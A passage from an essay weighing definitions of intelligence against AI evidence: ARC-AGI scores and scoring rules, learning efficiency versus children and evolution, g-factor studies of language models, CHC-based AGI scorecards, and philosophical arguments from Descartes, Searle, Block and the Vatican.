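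Two people took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on that year's competition. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation tested more than 400 untrained people and used only tasks that at least two had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

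The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks. According to IntuitionLabs' company blog, no system scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had the highest or joint highest score on all three tests in ARC Prize's published results.

| Test | Launch | Best score at or near launch | Best score in November 2026 |
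|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5% or less | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% |

The early and late scores do not always come from the same set of tasks, and ARC Prize has warned that the ARC-AGI-1 sets may differ in difficulty, but such differences can't explain changes this large.

### What the scores measure

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions the machine takes. The Foundation ranks the people who completed a level by how few actions they needed and uses someone at or near the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. It then divides that person's number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. A machine that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

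The score also depends on how testers connect the model to the game. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup that preserves its reasoning between moves, but 70.3% with the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the earlier GPT-5.6. Human players can remember their reasoning between moves, so the setup that preserves it seems the fairer comparison with people.

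With that setup, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is strong evidence that machines can learn unfamiliar games from very little experience with them.

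This result is weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because the score counts only actions. It leaves out thinking between moves, although the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game. It also leaves out training before the test. The Foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on very large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colour code in its reasoning, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the code. The Foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such preparation less useful, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of other small games.

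Some of the skill can also come from the people who write software around a model. Such software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. The system tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and saves the confirmed rules in files. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices in design and training, which makes it hard to say how much of the score comes from the model.

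Training a small model from scratch is a cleaner way to study learning efficiency, because its training data is known. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one on about a thousand puzzles, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reported that another such model, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. These scores are far below those of the large models, and Vakde considers the test unsolved as a measure of data efficiency.

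### Children and language models

The difference in data is most familiar in language. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Alex Warstadt and colleagues put a child's language input at less than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much.

This ratio alone doesn't compare their intelligence, because Chollet required both learners to reach the same level of skill. Llama 3 can write computer programs and answer questions about law in several languages, which most 13-year-olds can't. The word count also leaves out some of what children learn from, since they can see and touch the things people talk about and ask questions.

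The BabyLM competition gets closer to a fair comparison by limiting entrants to 100 million words or, in a harder version, 10 million. In the first round, the winning models outperformed some models that had trained on trillions of words. In the second round, which Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2024, the best entry was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. Entries that used more computation tended to do better, and no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models. A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child hears, though often by going through the same text many times. Most of the 100,000-fold difference probably arises because large models learn much else and their makers have little need to economise on text. But the BabyLM models still fall short of people on many language tests, so children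 probably learn language more efficiently.

### Should evolution count as training?

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If all that evolution counts as training, humans may have used far more data than any language model.

Chollet's formula counts what a newborn inherits from evolution, but not how many animals lived and died to produce it. He thought this inheritance contains little knowledge specific to humans. Evolution passes information into DNA very slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for a long time. Humans also share most of their innate knowledge with other primates. The genome's small size supports this view. Its roughly three billion letters, of four kinds, would fit into 750 megabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 60 terabytes.

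Even a short inherited rule for how to learn could save an enormous amount of data. Chollet regarded innate ways of learning as part of intelligence itself, and thought that only innate knowledge should count against a person's score. He admitted that the boundary between the two is blurred. The brain's machinery for navigation, for instance, could count as either. People can therefore classify more of the human inheritance as ways of learning if they want humans to come out ahead, or as knowledge if they favour machines.

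We could similarly count a language model's initial training as either priors or experience. The choice can matter a lot, because priors can never exceed 1, whereas Slow's experience came to 400. Either way, we should treat humans and machines alike. We can compare a newborn with an untrained network, in which case the child needs far less text to learn a language, or an adult with a trained model, in which case GPT-6 Astra needs fewer moves than most people to learn a new game. But it would be unfair to count all the text the model has read while ignoring the decades of experience, perhaps including video games, that adult testers brought to ARC-AGI-3.

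### The slow chess master

Chen and colleagues argued in their *Nature* commentary that learning efficiency doesn't matter much to intelligence, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in a comment on Daily Nous that the difference between infants and language models is far too large for this comparison. She thought the simplest explanation was that babies recognise patterns while language models rely on the sheer amount of data.

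The reply is correct about chess. If the two masters play equally well, how long they trained doesn't matter to someone choosing between them for tomorrow's match. But Chollet and his opponents disagree about whether the two are equally intelligent, and equal skill at chess doesn't settle that. If both masters had a year to learn Go, which neither has played, most people would expect the one who learned chess in a year to do better. That prediction could be wrong, since the slower master may have had less time or worse teachers, but the example shows that learning speed can give us information that present skill does not.

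Needing many examples to learn a skill can matter less for machines than for people, because machines can practice much faster. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. A machine that learns inefficiently can still become the best in the world at a skill it can practice this quickly. But it may never get good enough to be useful when examples are rare, as with a new disease that has infected only twenty people.

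### What would count as surpassing us

Chollet's definition does not exclude machines. He wrote that there is no reason to assume in advance that human efficiency is an upper limit, and that a system that generalized better than people, or over a broader range of tasks, would be more intelligent than humans. To compare a machine with people, researchers would choose tasks that both can learn, set a level of skill that both can reach, make sure their prior knowledge is comparable, and see which needs less experience to reach that level.

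A machine that beats every human expert in some field does not necessarily meet these conditions, because its skill may come from training on large amounts of data. Under this definition, the argument that machines can surpass us would need its last premise, about the advantages of machines, to concern how well they learn and not just how well they perform. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence of that kind so far, but they cover only one kind of game and don't account for what the models learned beforehand. Defenders of human superiority face the same difficulty, since nobody has measured a person's priors either.

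## Intelligence as the set of human mental abilities

Psychologists who test intelligence have mostly given people many different mental tests and looked for patterns in the scores, rather than starting from a definition. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and rotating shapes in their heads. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

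Spearman explained the pattern by a single general ability, which he called *g*. To extract a *g factor* from test results, statisticians find the weighted sum of each person's scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, this sum accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%, of the variation. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 10%. In real human data, the g factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%, though the share depends on the method.

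The pattern is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, and that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. The cause of the pattern is less clear. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities. Any two tests would then share some of these abilities, so their scores would correlate even if the mind had no single general ability. Researchers have also found a g factor in mice, dogs and orangutans, so the pattern is not exclusive to humans.

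Later psychologists put more specific abilities underneath g. The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll* (CHC) theory has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities in the middle and many narrow ones at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC, though Howard Gardner and others reject the idea of one general intelligence.

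### An IQ is a rank

An IQ score measures how a person ranks among other people, usually of the same age. Test makers give the test to a large sample and convert ranks into points on a bell curve. Someone who does better than half the sample gets 100, better than 84% gets 115, and better than about 98% gets 130. A person who ranked first among all eight billion people would get about 195.

Suppose machine A does slightly better than the best human reasoner, while machine B takes a minute to solve problems that would take that person a thousand years. Both outrank every human, so both get an IQ of 195. Extending the scale with raw scores wouldn't separate them if both answered all 60 questions on a test correctly. If people average 30 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 8, a perfect score is 3.75 standard deviations above average, so both machines would get an IQ of about 156. A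 test with harder questions would have given them a different IQ.

IQ points do not measure amounts of intelligence, even within the human range. An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. So saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning, although the machine may still be far better than us at particular tasks.

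### A scorecard for machines

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used CHC to compare machines with people without computing an IQ. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten domains based on CHC's broad abilities, adapted human tests for each, and made each domain worth 10 points out of 100.

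| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, their worst result. The tests include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend, or following a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 also got no points for avoiding made-up facts, for visual reasoning such as mentally folding a shape, or for keeping a musical beat.

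Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so newer models have no official scores. Some of the old scores are probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since shown much the same ability in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The total depends heavily on the equal weights. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that other weights could be reasonable, and warned that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommended reporting all ten scores along with the total. CHC places some limits on the choice of domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the scorecard with fixing its domains in advance,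 so that a company cannot drop the ones its system fails. But it distinguishes CHC's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI.

It is also unclear how much help a machine may use. Language models can make up for poor long-term memory by processing a huge amount of text at once or searching saved notes. Hendrycks and colleagues called such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. But if intelligence is defined as a capacity, a system that reliably recalls last week's conversation can remember, whether or not it uses notes. They also object that the workarounds require a lot of computation and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. This objection is stronger because it concerns what the system can do.

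A score of 100% would mean that a machine had reached the human standard in every domain, but it would not show how far the machine exceeded that standard. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proved a famous conjecture could not score higher in that domain.

### Levels, percentiles and minimal AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates systems by how well they perform and how general they are. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Each level can apply to a narrow or a general system, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. According to the summary *AGI Defined*, Morris and colleagues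 considered the large models of their time "emerging AGI".

DeepMind followed this with a more detailed proposal for testing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to the machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the machine outperformed.

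This list differs from the one Hendrycks and colleagues used. Speed counts for 10 points on their scorecard, but Burnell and colleagues report it separately because it depends partly on hardware. The DeepMind scheme includes metacognition and social cognition as faculties, while the scorecard has no domains for them. Both groups drew on research about human minds, so such research evidently does not determine a single list. Burnell and colleagues also propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

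The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. A machine could score above the median for adults with secondary education and still be worse than almost every professional in each field. Burnell and colleagues warned that even a machine at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability.

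Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and co-authored the 2026 proposal, uses a lower threshold that he calls *minimal AGI*, meaning an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. The Decoder reported that he distinguishes this from full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. To pass his test for minimal AGI, a system has to do all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it search for months for one it fails. The Decoder also reported that Legg saw a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

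A single weakness can prevent a system from being minimal AGI, however capable it is elsewhere. Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that the models of early 2026 were not AGI because they were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but worse than almost all humans at others. Such a system could surpass us in much of science before it matched us in everything.

### Do AI models have a g factor?

Other researchers have looked for Spearman's pattern in AI models, using benchmarks as the tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

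Krakauer found a stronger pattern in 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a sample of 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Zhu analysed 96 configurations of recent models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
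| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The methods differ, so small differences between these figures mean little, but all of them are above the usual human range. This may be due more to the samples than to the models. If psychologists tested a group of people aged from two to twenty, they would also find a very strong general factor, because the older ones would do better at everything. AI models similarly improve with each generation. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the factor's share of the variation common to the tests by about 15 percentage points. Most of the pattern therefore remains after adjusting for release date.

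Krakauer also found that the factor may be weakening as developers specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group had only four models, too few to confirm a change.

As with people, the correlations between models' scores on different benchmarks do not reveal their cause. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that models may have one deep ability that improves their performance at everything, or that developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both cases. In Epoch AI's data, one component accounted for about half the variation. A second, much weaker component separated out models that were good at working as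 agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that best fitted this pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for many separate abilities, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. If that is right, progress on tested tasks gives less reason to expect progress on untested ones.

None of these studies places machines on the human scale. A g factor describes how test-takers in a group differ from one another, and it could appear in a group of models even if they all scored lower than any child. Krakauer's scale runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, and doesn't show where a person would fall.

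### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Asking people to repeat a string of digits is a useful part of an intelligence test because people who can repeat more digits also tend to reason better. A tape recorder can repeat thousands of digits but can't reason at all, so its score on this task isn't evidence of any other ability.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, made this objection in general form. They compared giving human tests to language models with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. In the standard model of a test, the score on each question is

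score = α + λ × ability + noise

where α sets how easy the question is and λ, the *loading*, is how strongly the answer depends on the ability. Test makers estimate these values from human answers. *Measurement invariance* holds if test-takers with the same underlying ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. In the case of the digits, the recorder's score does not depend on reasoning ability, so the test is not invariant between people and recorders. Sühr and colleagues argued that researchers must check for invariance before they treat a machine's score as a measure of a human trait.

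The worked example for this objection is a personality test, and the objection is weaker against ability tests. A model that ticks "I am outgoing" may not be outgoing in any sense, but a model that solves an unfamiliar equation has completed the task being tested. Someone who defines intelligence as a capacity can count that success without asking whether the model used the same mental process as a person. The objection is stronger against conclusions about untested tasks, because those conclusions rely on experience with people.

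Training data makes such conclusions even riskier. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their general factor reflected intelligence or only achievement, since a model may have learned the material or even the answers in advance. They described a 2011 proposal by the psychologist Douglas Detterman, made after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for experts to write a new set of IQ tests for computers. At the harder of two levels, programmers could not add data or algorithms to suit the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended rewording questions to catch memorised answers. Testing ten domains separately also helps, because it leaves fewer abilities to guess at.

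### Humans as the yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues called humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", which describes what exists now and does not define intelligence. Under their definition, a machine could become another example. Measuring machines against humans does not make intelligence exclusive to humans, just as James Watt's rating of steam engines in horsepower did not imply that only horses could pull things. But horsepower is a fixed unit, so an engine can be rated at 500 horsepower, while a percentile scale of human ability ends at the best human.

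Critics can fairly object that a list of human abilities is biased towards humans. A machine gets no credit for abilities we lack, such as a bat's echolocation, and is marked down for lacking human abilities it may not need. A system that made great discoveries in physics would still lose a point on the scorecard if it could not keep a beat. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledged that their example questions, which are in English, are not culturally neutral. Burnell and colleagues accepted that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and thought that machines probably have cognitive processes that humans lack.

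The usual defence of this definition is that people disagree about whether crows, companies or current AI systems are generally intelligent, but nearly everyone agrees that humans are. Starting from the agreed case gives researchers something to test. It is also useful in practice, because most jobs and institutions were designed by people for people, and a machine with a serious weakness in one human mental ability will probably fail at some of them. This is a good reason to use human abilities to judge whether a machine can do what we do, but a weaker reason to rank minds in general by them, because a machine could fall short of humans in a few abilities and still be better than us at most of what we use intelligence for.

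## Intelligence as something only humans, or only living beings, have

Some philosophers and theologians reject any definition of intelligence that a machine could meet just by performing well. A few hold that only humans are intelligent. Others hold that intelligence requires life or understanding, which would exclude computers but might include crows and octopuses. These claims need different replies, because an intelligent octopus would refute the claim that only humans are intelligent but not the claim that intelligence requires life.

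### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes made a famous argument that only humans have reason. He thought of animals' bodies, and our own, as machines. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape, he wrote, we could not tell it from a real ape. But he thought two tests would always expose a machine that imitated a human.

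One test is conversation. Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even cried out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but not one that arranged words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. The other test is range. Descartes thought a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others. He called reason "an universal instrument" that we can use on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He considered it "morally impossible" (impossible for all practical purposes) for a machine to have enough different organs to cope with everything that happens in life.

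Descartes thought animals fail both tests. Magpies and parrots can utter words but don't show that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs to express their thoughts. Some animals are more skilful than us at one task, but he took this as evidence against reason, since the same animals show no skill at many others. He compared them to a clock, which measures time better than we can.

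Descartes' comparison with the clock is still a good answer to anyone who treats one superhuman skill as proof of intelligence. But he was wrong about conversation, because language models give fitting answers to almost anything people type. He wrongly assumed that a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action. A universal Turing machine needs only a different program, and a single language model can write a sonnet, explain a law and correct a proof. Range is a harder test than a single skill, and machines still have odd gaps, such as GPT-5's failure to store new long-term memories. But people have gaps too, so a follower of Descartes would have to explain which gaps show a lack of reason.

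Descartes also believed that the reasoning soul cannot arise from matter and that God must create it separately. A machine that passed both tests would not disprove this, but it would remove the evidence he gave in the *Discourse*, that no machine could do what reason does.

### Comparing relations

More recently, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argued in *Darwin’s mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind, and not just in degree as Charles Darwin thought. Many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as whether two shapes look alike, but they thought that only humans can compare relations between things that look nothing alike. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues thought that this ability partly explains why only humans have grammatical language and theories about hidden causes.

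Psychologists have used a matching task to look for something like it in animals. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two identical shapes (AA), and has to choose between another identical pair (BB) and a mismatched one (CD). If the sample is a mismatched pair, the right choice is another mismatched pair. The choices contain none of the shapes in the sample, so the animal has to match the relation. Chimpanzees with some experience using tokens as symbols have passed, and so have three orangutans and a gorilla without any such training.

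Penn and colleagues replied that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness. It could estimate how varied each display is, then choose the display with about the same variety. An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues in 2001 supports this explanation. They taught two baboons and two people to match displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. Both species could also do the task with new icons. Reducing the sample from 16 icons to two made no significant difference to the people. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different.

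A measure of variety called *entropy* explains this pattern. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 bits, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different icons have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from 0. Someone who thinks of "same" and "different" as a yes-or-no matter would consider two different icons just as different as sixteen.

Crows have done better in one respect. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows trained only to pick the card that matched a sample went on to match relations without further training. Long practice at the task therefore can't explain their success. But the crows could still have been matching the amount of variety, so the result does not refute Penn and colleagues.

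Other psychologists thought the conclusion went too far. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, Wasserman (2008) suggested that Penn and colleagues might be too quick to dismiss animals' abilities, although his own experiments had linked the performance of pigeons and baboons to entropy. Suddendorf (2008) argued that the gap looks so wide because the other hominids, our closest relatives, are all extinct. If he is right, humans are alone partly because of a historical accident. Penn and colleagues did not change their view.

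Even if they are right about every living animal, machines may still have the ability. They describe human thought as approximating a *physical symbol system*, which builds structured symbols and transforms them according to rules. The standard example is a digital computer. Machines have also become very good at the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which require finding a relation that several pairs of grids share.

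### Octopuses

Penn and colleagues did not deny that animals can solve problems. In *Fighting human hubris*, Hoffmann (2023) used octopuses to argue that intelligence comes in several forms. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived about 600 million years ago and probably resembled a small, flattened worm, so octopuses' large nervous systems evolved separately from ours. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, which can taste, touch and move without direction from the brain.

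Hoffmann describes an experiment on whether the brain can also steer an arm. Scientists built a transparent maze with a treat in one compartment. To reach it, an octopus had to send an arm out of the water, where the arm could no longer find its way by taste, so the octopus had to guide it by sight. Most of the octopuses succeeded.

Some wild octopuses also carry coconut shell halves. The shells give no protection while being carried and force the octopus to walk awkwardly, as if on stilts, but it can later put them together as a shelter. But octopuses learn simple mazes slowly, and in a well-known experiment they opened a bottle to get food only if they had opened containers before.

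These results show flexible behaviour, not abstract reasoning, so a defender of human uniqueness can accept all of them. But if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter proposed, an octopus has some. Anyone who wants to reserve the word for humans has to define it by a more demanding ability, such as comparing relations, and a machine with that ability would then be intelligent too.

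### The intellect of a whole person

A constitutive definition can exclude both octopuses and machines, however capable they become. The Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) describes human intelligence as "a faculty that pertains to the person in his or her entirety". Following Thomas Aquinas, it distinguishes *ratio*, or step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth that reasoning starts from. In its account, both belong to a being whose body and soul form a single nature. People develop their intelligence through their bodies and relationships, and can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. They also desire truth for its own sake, and ultimately God. AI, it says, has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

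The Vatican accepted that AI can already outdo people in many specialised fields. Its definition of intelligence does not depend on performance, so better machines would not refute it. Some of its other claims are about abilities, and researchers could test them. For example, it wrote that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and the word "currently" allows for change.

The emphasis on the body is less convincing as a requirement for intelligence in general. Robots have bodies, so the Vatican must mean a living body that feels. But it also wrote of "the Divine Intelligence that created all things", which did not develop by growing up or experiencing illness, and Catholic teaching holds that angels are intelligent and have no bodies. Embodiment and development are therefore features of human intelligence, and other kinds may not need them. A Catholic can still hold that every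 intellect is spiritual and that no machine has one, and nothing a machine does could disprove this.

The Vatican also had a moral reason for resisting the comparison. People who treat intelligence as the ability to perform tasks may start to value one another by the work they can do, and so place less value on those who are unconscious or ill. In its note, the Vatican answers that human dignity does not depend on skills or achievements. Someone who accepts this can call a machine more intelligent than a person without thinking that the person matters less.

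### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) meant his Chinese room to exclude computer programs but not animals. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, he imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which characters to send out in response to those that come in. If the rules are good enough, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, even though he has no idea what any of the characters mean.

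Searle thought that a computer is in the same position. His argument has three premises:

1. Programs handle symbols by their form alone.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.

It follows that running a program is never enough for having a mind. This contradicts what Searle called *strong AI*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to weak AI, which only simulates thought. He held that *intentionality*, the property of being about something, comes from causal features of the brain in both humans and animals. He thought a machine with the same causal powers could also think, but not merely because it ran a program.

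According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper. The whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

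This answer assumes that the man must understand whatever a system inside him understands. Defenders of the systems reply can deny that. One computer can simulate another that has a file the first cannot open. Similarly, the man's head might contain a Chinese speaker whose knowledge he cannot use. Searle found such ideas implausible, and many readers agree. But our intuitions may be unreliable because we picture a man with a manageable set of rules. Rules for fluent conversation could fill a library, and following them by hand might take more than a lifetime for a single answer.

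Another reply is to put the program in a robot, so that its symbols are connected to things the robot sees and handles. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols, and he wouldn't know what those meant either. Again, to conclude from this that the system doesn't understand, we have to assume that the man would share any understanding it had.

Searle granted from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If his argument works, a room could give better answers than any human and still understand nothing. To conclude that such a room is not intelligent, we would also have to assume that intelligence requires understanding.

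### The lookup table

Block's lookup table, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length, raises a different objection. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block asked whether intelligent behaviour depends on the information processing that produces it. If it does, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one was intelligent. On this view, an intelligent system needs neither life nor a soul, so a computer that worked out its replies might be intelligent, but one that only looked them up would not be.

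The philosopher Tim Maudlin revived the example in a 2026 Daily Nous comment about the article by Chen and colleagues. He wrote that a large enough table could handle any task that uses a keyboard, but that only the people who programmed it would be intelligent.

One reply is that such a table is impossible. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculated its size for conversations of just 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ such strings, and a 100-word reply takes about 1,300 bits, so the table would need about 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

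A real machine that converses well must therefore do more than look up whole answers. People can ask for the product of any two numbers, for example, and no finite list covers them all. Choi argued that the rulebook in Searle's room must contain a method for working out answers that its author never wrote down. To distinguish such methods from memorised lists, he defined a system's *intelligence density*:

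density = log₂ N ÷ C

Here C is the length in bits of the system's full description, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. The table below uses his rough figures for multiplication and treats each problem as having an independent output.

| System | C | N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of products of one-digit numbers | 700 bits | 100 | 0.0095 |
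| List of products of numbers up to 99 | 70,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.0002 |
| Long multiplication, numbers up to 99 | 800 bits | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 bits | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 8.3 |

A list has to grow with every new problem, so its density falls towards zero, whereas long multiplication stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density rises without limit, provided there is enough paper for the working. Choi calls this *knowing* a subject, as opposed to memorising it, and thinks both human brains and language models know things in this sense.

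The measure distinguishes working out an answer from looking it up, but it is not suitable for ranking minds. A short multiplication program has a much higher density at multiplication than a human brain, because a brain takes much longer to describe. Choi attributed the brain's low density to its breadth. The measure also does not assess whether the answers are correct, which someone has to judge separately. Choi thought he had refuted the premise that handling symbols is not enough for meaning, at least for tasks with checkable answers. He admitted that he had only reinterpreted Searle's premise about minds, by identifying intentionality with having a finite rule that generates the answers. Searle could reply that the man in the room has such a rule and still understands nothing.

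Maudlin called the point about size "true but beside the point". The table is meant to show that a system can give the right answers without being intelligent, and an imaginary case is enough for that. Once we accept that, how small such a system could be is an open question. He thought language models had shown that it need not be bigger than the visible universe.

Maudlin is right that a definition has to cover imaginary cases too, so we can't use the table's size to defend the claim that intelligence is nothing more than good answers. But the table gives us no reason to think language models are unintelligent. We call the table unintelligent because it only retrieves what someone else worked out. That reason doesn't apply to a system that solves problems nobody had solved, as AI did when it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Chollet's definition also excludes the table without excluding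 machines in general.

### Where the answers come from

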